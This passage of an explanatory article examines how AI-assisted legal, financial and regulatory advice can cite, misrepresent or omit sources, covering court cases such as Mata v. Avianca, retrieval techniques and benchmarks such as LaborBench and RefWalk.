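# Citations, confidence estimates and human review in AI-assisted legal, financial and regulatory advice

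## What makes professional advice from a model checkable, and how it goes wrong

Lawyers, financial advisers and compliance staff now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to research questions and draft advice. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a Law360 Pulse survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. The model may give these users an *evidence-linked answer*, in which individual claims cite specific passages in a statute, judgment, contract or rulebook that a reader can open and compare with the claims. An *unsupported answer* has no sources or cites sources that do not back its claims.

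A passenger is hurt on an international flight, the airline goes into bankruptcy in the United States, and the passenger sues more than two years after landing. Is the claim too late?

An unsupported answer might read, "No, the bankruptcy paused the two-year period, so the passenger still has time." A lawyer can judge whether this sounds plausible, but can only find out whether it is right by doing all the research that the model was meant to spare them.

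An evidence-linked answer would separate the claims. The Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel, extinguishes the right to damages after two years (link to Article 35). A bankruptcy filing halts most lawsuits against the bankrupt company (link to section 362(a) of the US Bankruptcy Code). The answer gives no link for whether the halt also pauses the two-year period, and marks that question as open. The lawyer can open Article 35 to check whether the answer describes it accurately, including its conditions (*fidelity*), and can check whether each passage supports the claim attached to it (*applicability*). If the answer had cited section 362(a) for the claim that the bankruptcy paused the period, the lawyer could have found the problem in a minute, because that section stops lawsuits and contains nothing about extending deadlines.

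Links don't show a reader what an answer has left out. For example, Section 108(c) of the Bankruptcy Code keeps some deadlines for suing a bankrupt party open until 30 days after notice that the halt on such suits has ended. An answer could omit this section and still look complete, with everything in it correctly described and linked.

### How a model writes, and what retrieval adds

Training adjusts a language model's internal numbers until it becomes good at predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous collection of text. To answer a question, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and the software picks one, appends it and repeats the process until the answer is finished. No step checks the answer against the text of any statute. *AI hallucinations*, from the University of the Basque Country, explains that when a model lacks information,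 it usually fills the gap with details that appear reasonable.

The most likely wording is very often true, and later rounds of training reward correct answers, which is why these systems are useful. Errors tend to be more common in details that appeared rarely or never in the training text, such as a docket number, the date an amendment took effect, or the third exception to a rule. Professional questions often depend on such details. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a paper in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, makes a similar point about academic references. It cites one test in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of references on scientific topics with broad consensus, well below earlier findings. It also argues that even the best tools make some errors.

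Fluency is a poor guide to whether a model's advice is reliable. In people, polish is at least a hint of competence, since a colleague who cites a case by name, volume, page, court and year has nearly always looked at it. A model can produce the same citation without having consulted the case, because the format is so regular. In *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses*, Anthropic warns that quotations from its model may look authoritative without being grounded in fact, and tells users to review the sources Claude cites when it searches the web.

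All this applies most directly to a *closed-book answer*, which the model writes from what it learned in training, with no documents supplied. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), software first searches a collection of documents, such as a country's published judgments, and adds the passages it finds to the model's input along with the question. The model then writes its answer from those passages. Because the software has a record of where each passage came from, it can attach links to the sources.

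A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system still writes by prediction, and its search can fail too. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* describes a 2024 test of RAG-based research tools from the legal publishers LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools made fewer errors than a general-purpose model but still made some. Sometimes the search missed the right authority or returned one from the wrong jurisdiction or period. Sometimes the answer repeated a false premise in the question. For example, one tool's answer attributed Justice Ginsburg's dissent from the US Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage to her views on international copyright, when she had actually joined the majority. Those products have changed since, but RAG systems can still fail in the same ways.

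### Fabrication, misrepresentation, omission

*Fabrication* means citing a source that does not exist or quoting words that the source does not contain. An invented judgment is the familiar legal example. In finance, a model might quote a sentence that appears nowhere in the annual report it cites. In regulation, Stanford HAI reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, produced a statutory provision that does not exist.

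An invented case is the easiest error to catch, because no one who looks it up will find it. The Free Law Project, a US nonprofit that publishes court records, offers a free tool for checking whether a cited case exists. Invented quotations from a real case are harder to catch, because a lookup will still find the case. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) reproduces a court filing that cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* correctly but quoted two sentences, about a lawyer's duty to monitor compliance, that do not appear in the opinion.

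*Misrepresentation* means citing a real source for something it does not say or support. A recent Delaware case shows how close it is to fabrication. In January 2026 a lawyer filed a brief, revised with an AI tool, that contained invented citations and quotations. Opposing counsel pointed them out, and a corrected brief followed the next day. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) found that the correction had removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions. It still relied on a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for a principle about the financial stakes of fiduciaries, people legally bound to act for others. *Perconti* is about spending corporate funds for personal benefit and does not state that principle. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa) reports that the court later ordered the lawyer, not the firm, to pay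 $2,500 personally.

An answer can make the same kind of error by dropping a condition. For example, a fund's prospectus might offer a 0.2% fee for the first year only, and an answer might cite it for a 0.2% fee without mentioning the time limit. Similarly, New York's court system adopted Part 161 in March 2026, which includes a model rule requiring careful review of AI-assisted filings. Individual judges choose whether to adopt the model rule, as Williams (2026) notes in *From Process to Evidence*. An answer that cited Part 161 for a review duty in every New York courtroom would be wrong, even though the source is real and on the right subject.

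Someone has to read the source closely to notice this. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a real case cited for the wrong proposition passes a search in KeyCite, a commercial citation-checking service, and that a quick skim may even confirm that the case concerns a related area of law.

*Omission* means leaving out a governing rule, exception or fact, so that nothing in the text shows the error. Williams reports a New York judge's complaint about "jurisdictional slippage", meaning AI-drafted filings that ignore the controlling decisions of the state's own appeals court. A financial example is advice that money taken out of a traditional US retirement account counts as taxable income, with no mention of the extra 10% tax that usually applies before the age of 59½. The answer about Part 161 can also fail this way if it correctly states that a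 particular judge has not adopted the model rule but leaves out an older New York rule that already makes everyone who signs a filing answerable for it.

A reviewer can find an omission without redoing the work if something in the answer leads to what is missing. One of the tools Stanford HAI describes gave the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current law after the Supreme Court had overruled it. The answer could have cited the old case accurately and still omitted the later decision. A reviewer could find that decision by looking up the old case in a citator, a database that records how later courts treated each judgment. Williams argues that reviewing the output cannot uncover an omission even in principle, since only redoing the work would reveal what is absent. That is slightly too strong, but it is right when nothing in the answer leads to the missing material. It is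 also right about a brief that needlessly concedes a point or drops a strong argument. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes did both, and names only one safeguard, a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

### Frequency, severity and detectability

So it is not enough to ask how often a model errs. Williams borrows a measure from risk analysis that has three parts: how often a failure occurs, how severe it is, and how likely someone is to catch it before it does harm. For a single kind of error, this can be written as

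expected harm per answer = *f* × (1 − *c*) × *s*

where *f* is the frequency of the error, *c* the chance of catching it in time, and *s* the average damage if nobody does.

To see why *c* matters, suppose that out of 1,000 answers, 30 contain a fabricated citation and 10 omit a governing exception. Checking catches 29 of the fabrications and 2 of the omissions, so one fabrication and eight omissions get through. If each does equal damage, the omissions do eight times as much harm as the fabrications, even though they were a third as common. Damage is seldom equal, though, since a missed deadline can end a claim while a wrong page number wastes an afternoon. The errors that matter to the person being advised are *consequential errors*, which survive checking and change what a client, court or regulator does.

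Most of the numbers needed to use the formula do not exist. According to Williams, studies of legal AI have measured how often particular tools fail at single points in time, but have not graded the severity of the failures or measured their detectability. A falling rate of fabrication is good news, but it affects only one term in the formula, and only for one kind of error.

### *Mata v. Avianca* and the count of court cases

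Public concern about unreliable AI advice dates largely from one lawsuit. Roberto Mata sued Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. The airline replied that he had sued too late, which raised the question of how its bankruptcy affected the two-year limit for suing. Mata's lawyer, who had practised only in state courts, researched the point with ChatGPT, and on 1 March 2023 a colleague signed and filed the result without reading any of the cases it cited. Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote in *Mata v. Avianca* that the filing relied on *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a federal appeals decision on this question. The clerk of the appeals court confirmed that no such ruling existed.

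Avianca's counsel had reported within two weeks that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they found did not support the points made. Mata's lawyer had also looked for the full text of *Varghese* and failed to find it, but he testified, "I just never thought it could be made up." When Judge Castel ordered copies of the decisions, the lawyers submitted texts that ChatGPT had also generated. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made clear that standing by the fake cases had counted heavily against them.

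Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists such rulings from Brazil and Western Australia a few weeks before *Mata*. Its entry for *Mata* lists seven misrepresented authorities as well as ten fabricated ones.

Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started the database in April 2025. By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, though Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, with 117 cases so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline to better models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

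He may well be right, but the count alone can't settle it, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. When the database was smaller, *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, which sells software to law firms, compared about 955 American entries with some 40 million US cases filed since January 2023, or one in roughly 41,000. Many of those cases presumably involved no AI, so the figure understates the risk in a filing that did. A better estimate of AI-assisted filings might start from a study Williams cites, in which a detector flagged AI-generated text in about 1% of sampled federal civil complaints in 2023 and about 18% in 2026. If use has grown that fast while recorded cases decline, the rate of recorded cases per AI-assisted filing has probably dropped a good deal. But detectors make mistakes, and complaints, which open a lawsuit, usually cite little case law.

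The numerator is also uncertain. Charlotin includes only matters that a court addressed in more than passing, so he omits errors that nobody noticed or that the parties quietly fixed. His coverage is strongest in the United States, where court records are easier to get. A few entries may not belong in the count, because no one confirmed that AI was used. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, likewise warns that inclusion in a British collection, which has just reached 100 entries, does not establish that anyone used AI. About 64% of those entries concern people without lawyers, but Lee stresses that this does not mean they err more often than lawyers do.

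A more troubling problem is that some errors are easier to catch than others. A register of caught mistakes will hold many fabrications, fewer misrepresentations and almost no omissions, whatever the true proportions. Errors also seem to be shifting toward the kinds that are harder to see. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a US federal appeals court, which observed in February that the problem now often appears as false quotes or statements of law. Recorded cases could therefore have fallen partly because a smaller share of errors is being caught.

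Financial and compliance advice appears to have no comparable public register. An opponent in court has good reason to look up the citations in a filing, but a client memo usually has no such reader. The known incidents come from reports that large accounting and consulting firms published or sold. Cole's *Why do AI models hallucinate?* lists three, though it is a newsletter and so a weaker source. Deloitte delivered an A$439,000 report to an Australian government department with invented quotations from a judge. EY withdrew a report after 16 of its 27 citations proved fabricated, misattributed or broken, and KPMG withdrew one in which only 5 of 45 citations checked out.

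## Finding the governing texts

A retrieval-augmented system can link only to passages that its search returns. If the search misses an exception, the model will usually leave it out of the answer, so many omissions start with the search.

To search the documents, software splits them into passages, scores each passage against the question, and adds the few that score highest to the model's input. A governing rule can be lost at any of these steps.

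### Cutting up a statute

The US Code contains about 33 million words, so the software has to divide it. The obvious unit is the numbered section, but sections vary widely in length. In *What Is the Law?*, Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025) cite one section that consists of a few words modifying other sections and another that contains tens of thousands of words.

The simple remedy is to cut long sections at a fixed length. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, divided state laws into chunks of 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Neighbouring chunks shared 200 tokens, so a sentence split at the edge of one chunk would usually appear whole in the other.

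Fixed-length cutting doesn't suit statutes, because legal sentences depend heavily on text elsewhere. For example, 22 U.S.C. § 9682(a)(1)(C) reads, in part, "any efficiencies or cost savings achieved", which imposes no duty on its own. The duty is in the opening words of the paragraph, which give the President 120 days to send Congress a reorganization plan covering a list of matters. The provision also mentions "the Corporation", which another section defines. When Surani and colleagues ran a general-purpose RAG system on this provision, it supplied the clauses immediately before and after, but neither the duty nor the definition.

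Their own system, the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), first splits a code into its smallest numbered units and records each one's place in the hierarchy. It then groups them into passages of about 1,000 words, because the team found that passages under 100 words lacked context and those over 2,000 were too complex for the model to process reliably. Each passage includes its headings, the definitions of terms it uses, the opening words of any list it belongs to, and any later text that modifies it. With this context, a reader or a model can interpret the fragment about cost savings.

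### Two kinds of search, and a way to combine them

The standard keyword method, BM25, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. Rare words add more to the score than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and BM25 lowers the scores of long passages because they contain more words of every kind. BM25 is good at finding a rule number or a defined term. It does badly when the question and the rule use different words, as when a compliance officer asks about "keeping customers' cash separate" and the rule uses the phrase "segregation of Client Money".

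Searching by meaning avoids this problem. A second, usually smaller model turns each passage into an *embedding*, a list of several hundred numbers. It has been trained to produce similar lists for texts with related meanings. The software converts the question in the same way and ranks passages by how closely their lists match the question's. This finds paraphrases but can fail to distinguish similar identifiers, so many systems use both methods.

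Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, combined them for the rulebooks of the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre with its own regulator. The two methods score on different scales, so the software first divides each score by the highest that any passage received for that question:

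combined score = α × (embedding score ÷ highest embedding score) + (1 − α) × (BM25 score ÷ highest BM25 score)

The weight α was 0.8, which favours meaning over keywords. Suppose a question names a reporting rule by number, and the search turns up three passages:

| Passage | Embedding score | BM25 score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty to report breaches | 0.90 | 6 | 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.90 |
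| The rule named in the question | 0.81 | 12 | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.92 |
| Exemption for some firms, in another chapter | 0.54 | 3 | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.53 |

Embeddings alone would have put the general duty first. The keyword score lifts the named rule above it.

The Abu Dhabi system then filters its search results. It takes the ten best passages, removes any that score below 0.7, and cuts off the rest of the list wherever the score falls by more than 0.2 from one passage to the next. It always keeps at least one passage. In the example, the filter removes the exemption, so the model receives the duty without its exception. Filtering is useful because irrelevant passages can mislead a model. It also suited the study's answer metric (whose failings are discussed later), which penalized answers for omitting obligations in the supplied passages, relevant or not.

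### What the Abu Dhabi figures mean for an adviser

Deußer and colleagues tested their search on ObliQA, a set of compliance questions paired with the passages that answer them. The collection held 13,705 passages from 40 documents. The main measure was Recall@10, the share of the needed passages that ranked in the top ten.

LegalBERT, a small model trained on legal text, initially had a recall of 0.256. Each question was then rewritten as a statement with about 80% of its words hidden, and the model was trained to restore them from the passage that supports the statement. This raised recall to 0.495. A further round of training, which moved each question's embedding closer to its own passage and away from other questions' passages, raised recall to 0.732. Adding BM25 raised it to 0.774.

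BM25, a keyword search method, reached 0.678 on its own, and E5-large-v2, a general-purpose embedding model, reached 0.758 without tuning. So the threefold improvement mostly reflects a weak starting point. Compared with the alternatives a firm might use, the tuned model gained about ten percentage points over keyword search and under two over the best off-the-shelf model. It is still useful for firms that must keep confidential questions on their own machines, because it is about a third the size of E5-large-v2.

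The remaining misses matter more to an adviser than the gain does. At a recall of 0.774, the top ten results omit about 226 of every 1,000 needed passages, and the filter may remove more. If an answer depends on two provisions and the misses are independent, the search finds both about 60% of the time (0.774²). With three provisions, it finds them all about 46% of the time. These numbers are rough because misses probably aren't independent, but a question with a rule, a condition and an exemption is harder than one with a single rule.

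About 76% of the questions in the original ObliQA dataset, which *RIRAG* (2024) introduced, need only one passage. Deußer and colleagues then dropped questions whose passages were split between their training and evaluation data, which further increased the share of single-passage questions in the test. They also reported results on the validation questions they had used to choose how long to train, so the figures may slightly overstate performance.

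The finished answer does not show for which questions the search missed a relevant text, so an answer that mentions no exemption is weak evidence that none exists. An adviser who needs to rule out exemptions has to search for them separately.

### Why legal text is hard to search

Rulebooks use similar wording for different obligations. When Deußer and colleagues checked for overlap between their training and evaluation questions, software flagged 139 pairs as nearly the same in meaning. On inspection, these pairs concerned different obligations, such as liquidity stress tests that appear under several rules. An embedding model correctly places such clauses close together, but an adviser needs to know which one applies to a given kind of firm.

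Definitions can be far from the rules they apply to. Section 41.4 of San Francisco's Administrative Code defines terms for all of Chapter 41. If a search returns only one of the chapter's other sections, the model has no sign that an ordinary-looking word has a special meaning there.

Cross-references can hide the answer from search. *CRAwLeR* (Jalocha and Michelsen, 2026) gives the example of a question about who gets their costs back when a police officer fails to complete training through the officer's own fault. The provision with the answer says that the police recover their costs "in the cases referred to in paragraph 4(1)". It mentions neither training nor fault, so a search by keyword or meaning wouldn't match it to the question. The only connection is through paragraph 4(1), which doesn't itself contain the answer.

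Jalocha and Michelsen built a test around such cases from Danish and Polish law. The best method they tried used a language model to read the surrounding document and add a short explanatory note to each passage before indexing. Recall@10 was still only 55% for Danish and 59% for Polish. They had deliberately removed questions that ordinary search could answer, so these results are for hard cases. They also checked the questions and found that about a fifth were flawed.

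The governing text also depends on the date. Article 219 of the French tax code sets the standard rate of corporate tax, which was 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022. The article number stayed the same and the wording hardly changed. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) tested eleven models on 209 questions about figures in force at particular dates. With an index of current law only, the search never returned the applicable version, and the models answered 2.7% of questions correctly. With an index of past versions, and software that picked the one in force on the date in the question, they answered 98.3% correctly.

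The 2.7% result was almost inevitable because the team had selected questions whose answers no longer appear in the current text. The 98.3% result is more informative. It shows that when the old versions are in the index and the question contains a date, the system nearly always chooses the right version, at least for simple figures. About 84% of the questions also named the article, which made the search easier.

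Until the end of 2024, a German tenant who objected to an eviction notice on grounds of hardship had to do so in a signed document. Since January 2025, an email has been enough. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested five language models on questions whose answers depend on changes like this. Some questions required the new law and others the old. Another model wrote 697 questions, of which legal experts kept 312. On questions about amendments made after its training, Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older Anthropic model, reached the correct outcome 24% of the time from memory, 63% with web search, and 87% when software limited the search to provisions in force on the relevant date. Even with that limit, its legal reasoning earned full marks only about half the time.

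Web search was noticeably worse on cases from before late 2014 than on later ones, perhaps because search engines favour current pages. The date filter can also fail, because it takes the date from the question. If a client forgets to mention when a contract was signed, the answer may describe the wrong law accurately and with good links.

### Following the cross-references

When rules are scattered, a system can search for an initial set of provisions and then follow their citations. The aim is *citation closure*, meaning a set containing every provision the answer depends on. *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (Ju and Lee, 2026) introduces RegOps-Bench, a test of this built from South Korea's rules on publicly funded research. The rules form five tiers, from statutes down to a practitioners' manual. Whether a grant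 can pay for something may depend on an obligation in the statute, a condition in a decree and a spending limit in an administrative notice.

Their retrieval system, RefWalk, works on a map of the citations between articles. A phrase such as "as prescribed by the Presidential Decree" becomes a link from the statute to the decree. Given a question, RefWalk proceeds as follows:

1. A language model extracts the topic and the conditions that matter, such as who is asking and when the event happened.
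2. An embedding search finds an initial pool of articles.
3. The software follows citations one step from those articles into other documents and adds what it finds, at a reduced score.
4. A ranking model orders the enlarged pool three times, once against the original question, once against the extracted topic and conditions, and once against both together.
5. Each article keeps its best rank of the three, which becomes a score of 1 ÷ (60 + rank).

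The last step ranks each article by the best of its three scores, instead of adding them up as is usual. Suppose article X ranks 1st on the extracted topic and 40th on the other two lists, while article Y ranks 10th on all three. Adding the scores puts Y ahead (0.043 to X's 0.036), but taking only the best score puts X ahead (0.0164 to Y's 0.0143). This is meant to protect a provision that matches the underlying legal issue but looks irrelevant to the client's wording. It made less than one point of difference to recall overall, though it helped more on questions that span several documents.

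RefWalk's top ten results included 63.8% of the governing articles, against 55.9% for embedding search alone. Ju and Lee also report *full coverage*, the share of questions for which the top ten contained every governing article. This measure comes closest to measuring omission, because a search that finds three of four governing articles may have missed the one that decides the case.

| Difficulty of question | Recall, embedding search | Recall, RefWalk | Full coverage, embedding search | Full coverage, RefWalk |
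|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article | 86.5% | 90.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% |
| Two articles, or a condition | 64.0% | 73.3% | 48.1% | 59.3% |
| Several articles or documents | 35.2% | 44.0% | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| Several, with conditions | 35.0% | 43.4% | 5.3% | 10.5% |

RefWalk doubled full coverage on the hardest questions but still missed at least one governing article on nearly nine in ten of them. The exact percentages warrant some caution because a language model wrote many of the questions, expanding 56 real ones into 231, and fixed rules determined which articles counted as governing. The steep decline in coverage as questions become more complex is more convincing because every system tested showed it. On a set of questions about HIPAA, the US health privacy law, plain keyword search alone found 94% of the relevant rules. Ju and Lee attribute the difference to HIPAA's flatter structure, so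 a firm can't assume that a search tool that does well on one body of rules will do well on another.

Software also has to recognise a citation before it can follow it. A tool described in *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) extracted cross-references from two EU laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. Almost everything it extracted was correct, but it found only 84% and 87% of the references. For example, it missed a mention of "paragraphs 1 and 2" with no article number. *ComplianceNLP* (2026) attributes 68% of the missed links in its own map of financial regulation to references that name no provision, such as "the provisions governing capital requirements".

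Following every link retrieves too much, because in a dense regulation the links soon lead almost everywhere. *Think Inside the Chunk* (2026), which works with a United Nations vehicle regulation, limits each passage to 50 linked items. Software also needs to follow citations backwards. An exception often cites the rule it overrides, but the rule may be decades older and not mention the exception, so software that only follows citations forwards from the rule will miss it.

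### LaborBench: fifty states and 1,647 questions

All the tests described so far measured research systems. LaborBench also covers commercial products, and it is based on work that lawyers do. Each US state has its own unemployment insurance law, and a team at the Department of Labor spends about six months compiling a 200-page comparison of them. Hariri and Ho turned the comparison into questions with known answers. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) then used 1,647 yes-or-no questions to test STARA and the fifty-state survey tools in Westlaw AI (Thomson Reuters) and Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis). A typical question asks whether a state lets unemployed people keep their benefits while starting a business.

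In the results below, *precision* is the share of a tool's "yes" answers that were right, and *recall* is the share of the true "yes" answers that it found, so a tool with low recall misses many of them.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Standard RAG | 66% | 57% | 81% |
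| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The two commercial tools failed in opposite ways. Westlaw AI answered "yes" far too often, producing 596 false positives. When asked whether Alaska may deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, it answered "yes" and cited four provisions, which cover child support, arrangements with other states, overpaid unemployment benefits and the food stamp programme's own collections. None of them authorises the deduction, which a lawyer could discover by reading all four.

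Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the provisions on the Department's list. Those errors are harder to discover, because a state missing from a survey has no citation to open. The tool's answers also depended on how many states a query covered. When the researchers compared a survey of all states with queries about three states at a time on 24 questions, half the answers changed. Accuracy rose from 66% to 83% with the smaller queries, which suggests that the full survey was less thorough so that it could finish faster.

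Westlaw AI accepted only 300 characters of input, so the researchers had to shorten the background that explained each question. For one question on farm workers, the other tools received more than 1,500 characters defining farms, agricultural labour and what counted as a difference from federal law, while Westlaw AI received a few short sentences. In another published example, the Westlaw prompt is about misconduct in earlier jobs instead of rules on alcohol and drugs. Either that table contains a mistake or Westlaw AI answered a different question. The input limit is a defect in a research tool, but the score doesn't show how well Westlaw AI would do with a full question.

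The standard RAG row also needs correcting. Its figures match the average of all the RAG set-ups that Hariri and Ho tested, although the paper's table describes them as the best system's results. The table gives 66% accuracy, while the abstract gives 70%. The most accurate single set-up reached about 72%, which narrows STARA's lead from 17 points to 11. The set-ups used 2024 models, several of them small and cheap, so their results are little guide to what standard RAG could do with a current model.

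STARA's advantage comes partly from the preparation of passages described earlier and partly from how many provisions it checks. A broad keyword filter selects candidate provisions, and a language model then checks each one against the question, rather than only the five or ten best matches. Running one question across fifty states takes about 3.3 hours.

The rise from 83% to 92% came from checking the answer key. The researchers read the statutes for the 181 cases where STARA's answer was "yes" and the Department's comparison had "no". They found that STARA was right in 135 of them and the government's lawyers had missed the provision. For example, the Department listed California as waiving the repayment of overpaid benefits only for financial hardship, but the statute also protects people who were not at fault if recovery would be unfair. A claimant advised from the official table might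 have repaid money they could have kept.

The fair comparison is between STARA's 83% and the commercial tools' 58% and 64%, because the corrections behind the 92% were made only for STARA's apparent errors. In a smaller check on three questions, 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 apparent false positives and 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 also turned out to be right. On a corrected key, Westlaw AI might gain up to eight points because it answered "yes" so often, while Lexis+ AI would lose points wherever it had missed the same provisions as the Department. Even the fair comparison comes from a team that includes STARA's developers.

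The corrected recall of 89% is probably too high as well. Nobody rechecked the cases that STARA and the Department both marked "no", so any provision that both missed counts as a correct answer. Any measure of omissions based on a human list has the same problem. On earlier tasks, such as finding federal crimes, STARA found more than 99% of the provisions that people had already listed, but that figure doesn't show how many provisions both STARA and those people missed.

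Two questions accounted for 24 of STARA's 69 known misses. One asked whether a state covers more non-profit employers than federal law requires. States express this in many ways, and the keyword filter sometimes discarded the relevant provision before the model could read it. In Utah, Oregon and Nevada, the rule on looking for part-time work was in regulations or agency policy, and STARA had searched only statutes. A better model would not have helped in either case, because the model never received the text.

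A model can also give a wrong answer after the search has found the right text. Hariri and Ho checked 30 answers from their own RAG systems by hand. The search had put the right provision among its top five results in 93% of cases, but the model cited it in only 73%.

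## Linking each claim to its source

After the search finds the right passage, the system still has to link it to the right sentence in the answer. Developers do this in three main ways: the model cites sources as it writes, the model picks out quotations first and writes only from those, or a separate step attaches sources to a finished draft. Software can confirm that a cited passage exists and that a quotation matches it word for word, so a well-built system can prevent most fabricated citations and quotations. Checking whether the passage supports the claim is much harder, and all three methods can produce citations that don't.

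### Citing while writing

Most systems that use outside documents retrieve them before the model writes. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, puts the share at 58%, against 18% for systems that look for evidence afterwards. Citing during writing usually works like this:

1. Software labels each retrieved passage, for example "block 7", and adds the labelled passages to the model's input.
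2. The model writes the answer and puts a label after each claim.
3. Software looks up each label and turns it into a link.

OpenAI's *Citation formatting* advises developers to have the model write only a short citation label and let their own software work out which lines to highlight, because combining the two tasks too early tends to cause formatting errors. Software can also reject any label that matches no supplied passage, so every link leads to a real document. The model can still attach a real label to the wrong claim or leave a claim uncited.

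This protection depends on giving the model the documents. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) asked 21 models to name from memory the cases that real US court opinions had cited. None scored above 7 out of 100. The test was harsh, since it counted a relevant case as wrong if the court hadn't cited it, and newer models may do better. But scores this low show why a legal tool shouldn't take citations from a model's memory.

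Anthropic's *Citations* describes a commercial version of the design. Software splits each supplied document into sentences, the model cites one or more of them in a standard format, and the software copies out the text at that location, so the model can't misquote it. In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic guaranteed that every citation would lead to a valid place in the documents. That guarantee doesn't cover citations the model leaves out. The current page warns developers who extract data that a value may come back without a citation, and that a prompt demanding only structured data may produce few citations or none. Thomson Reuters, in a customer quotation published by Anthropic, said it had first built its own citation system for its legal assistant CoCounsel and found it hard to maintain.

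*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of getting a model to quote its evidence after each claim. The simplest was to ask for an exact quotation. In the strictest, software limited the model's choice of each next word fragment so that a quotation could only continue with text from the cited document. This rules out misquotation, but the model sometimes failed to produce a valid citation. After three retries, the system replied that it couldn't answer, which happened around 40% of the time on one set of general-knowledge questions.

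The third method let the model quote freely and then corrected inexact quotations. If a quotation didn't match the cited document, software replaced it with the most similar passage there, as long as at least 70% of the distinct words across the two appeared in both. A quotation can meet this threshold even if it reverses a rule's meaning. If a rule contains 13 different words and the model's quotation drops only the word "not", the overlap is 12 out of 13, or 92%. The software would restore the "not" in the quotation but leave the model's claim unchanged. A reader who checked only that the quotation was genuine would miss the contradiction.

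The results below are for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Each score, from 0 to 100, combines precision and recall in choosing the right document and then the right passage in it.

| Method | General questions: document | General questions: passage | Biomedical: document | Biomedical: passage | 32 expert fields: document | 32 expert fields: passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked to quote | 34 | 13 | 58 | 6 | 56 | 6 |
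| Forced to quote exactly | 75 | 55 | 43 | 17 | 66 | 27 |
| Near misses repaired | 81 | 62 | 49 | 24 | 54 | 28 |

The model found the right document far more often than the right passage. The passage scores somewhat understate the citations' quality, because a passage counted as right only if it overlapped with the one marked in advance, and a document may support a claim in several places. When GPT-5.4 judged whether each quotation supported its claim, all three methods scored well. Yeginbergen and colleagues tested only two small models, so a current commercial model could do much better. They caution that their findings may not apply to legal or financial questions.

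The study also found that, on the biomedical questions, 81.8% of citations pointed to the first two of the five documents supplied with each question. In advice work, an exception in the fourth document could easily go unmentioned even though the search had found it. The models cited least on yes-or-no questions, often giving a bare "yes" or "no" first and any evidence later. Clients ask many such questions, such as whether a claim is too late.

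### Quoting first

In a stricter design, the system first selects the passages that bear on the question. Software then checks that each passage appears word for word in its source, and the model writes its answer using only the passages that pass. In the strictest version, the answer consists entirely of these quotations.

Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, built a system of this kind for research papers on language technology. They call it "hallucination-free", which is true in that it can't invent wording, but it can still select the wrong words. The best extractor scored 53.6 out of 100 for matching the words that human annotators had marked, and the best large language model scored 48.7. The test used only 100 pairs of questions and passages, and the annotators found the choice of words subjective. In one case they kept one 92-character sentence from a passage of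 about 4,700 characters. A legal tool that selects too little can do harm, for example by quoting a right of appeal without the exception that follows it.

Software can easily check quotations against their sources, but a match proves only that the source contains the words, and a mismatch doesn't always mean that the quotation is wrong. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) reports a check of 5.4 million quotations that a model had taken from descriptions of plants and animals. About 90% matched the source exactly. Nearly half of the rest came from a database field that the check hadn't searched, and some others failed only because of the way the database stored quotation marks. In court judgments, footnote numbers in the middle of sentences and words hyphenated across lines cause similar false alarms, so software should remove such differences before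 comparing.

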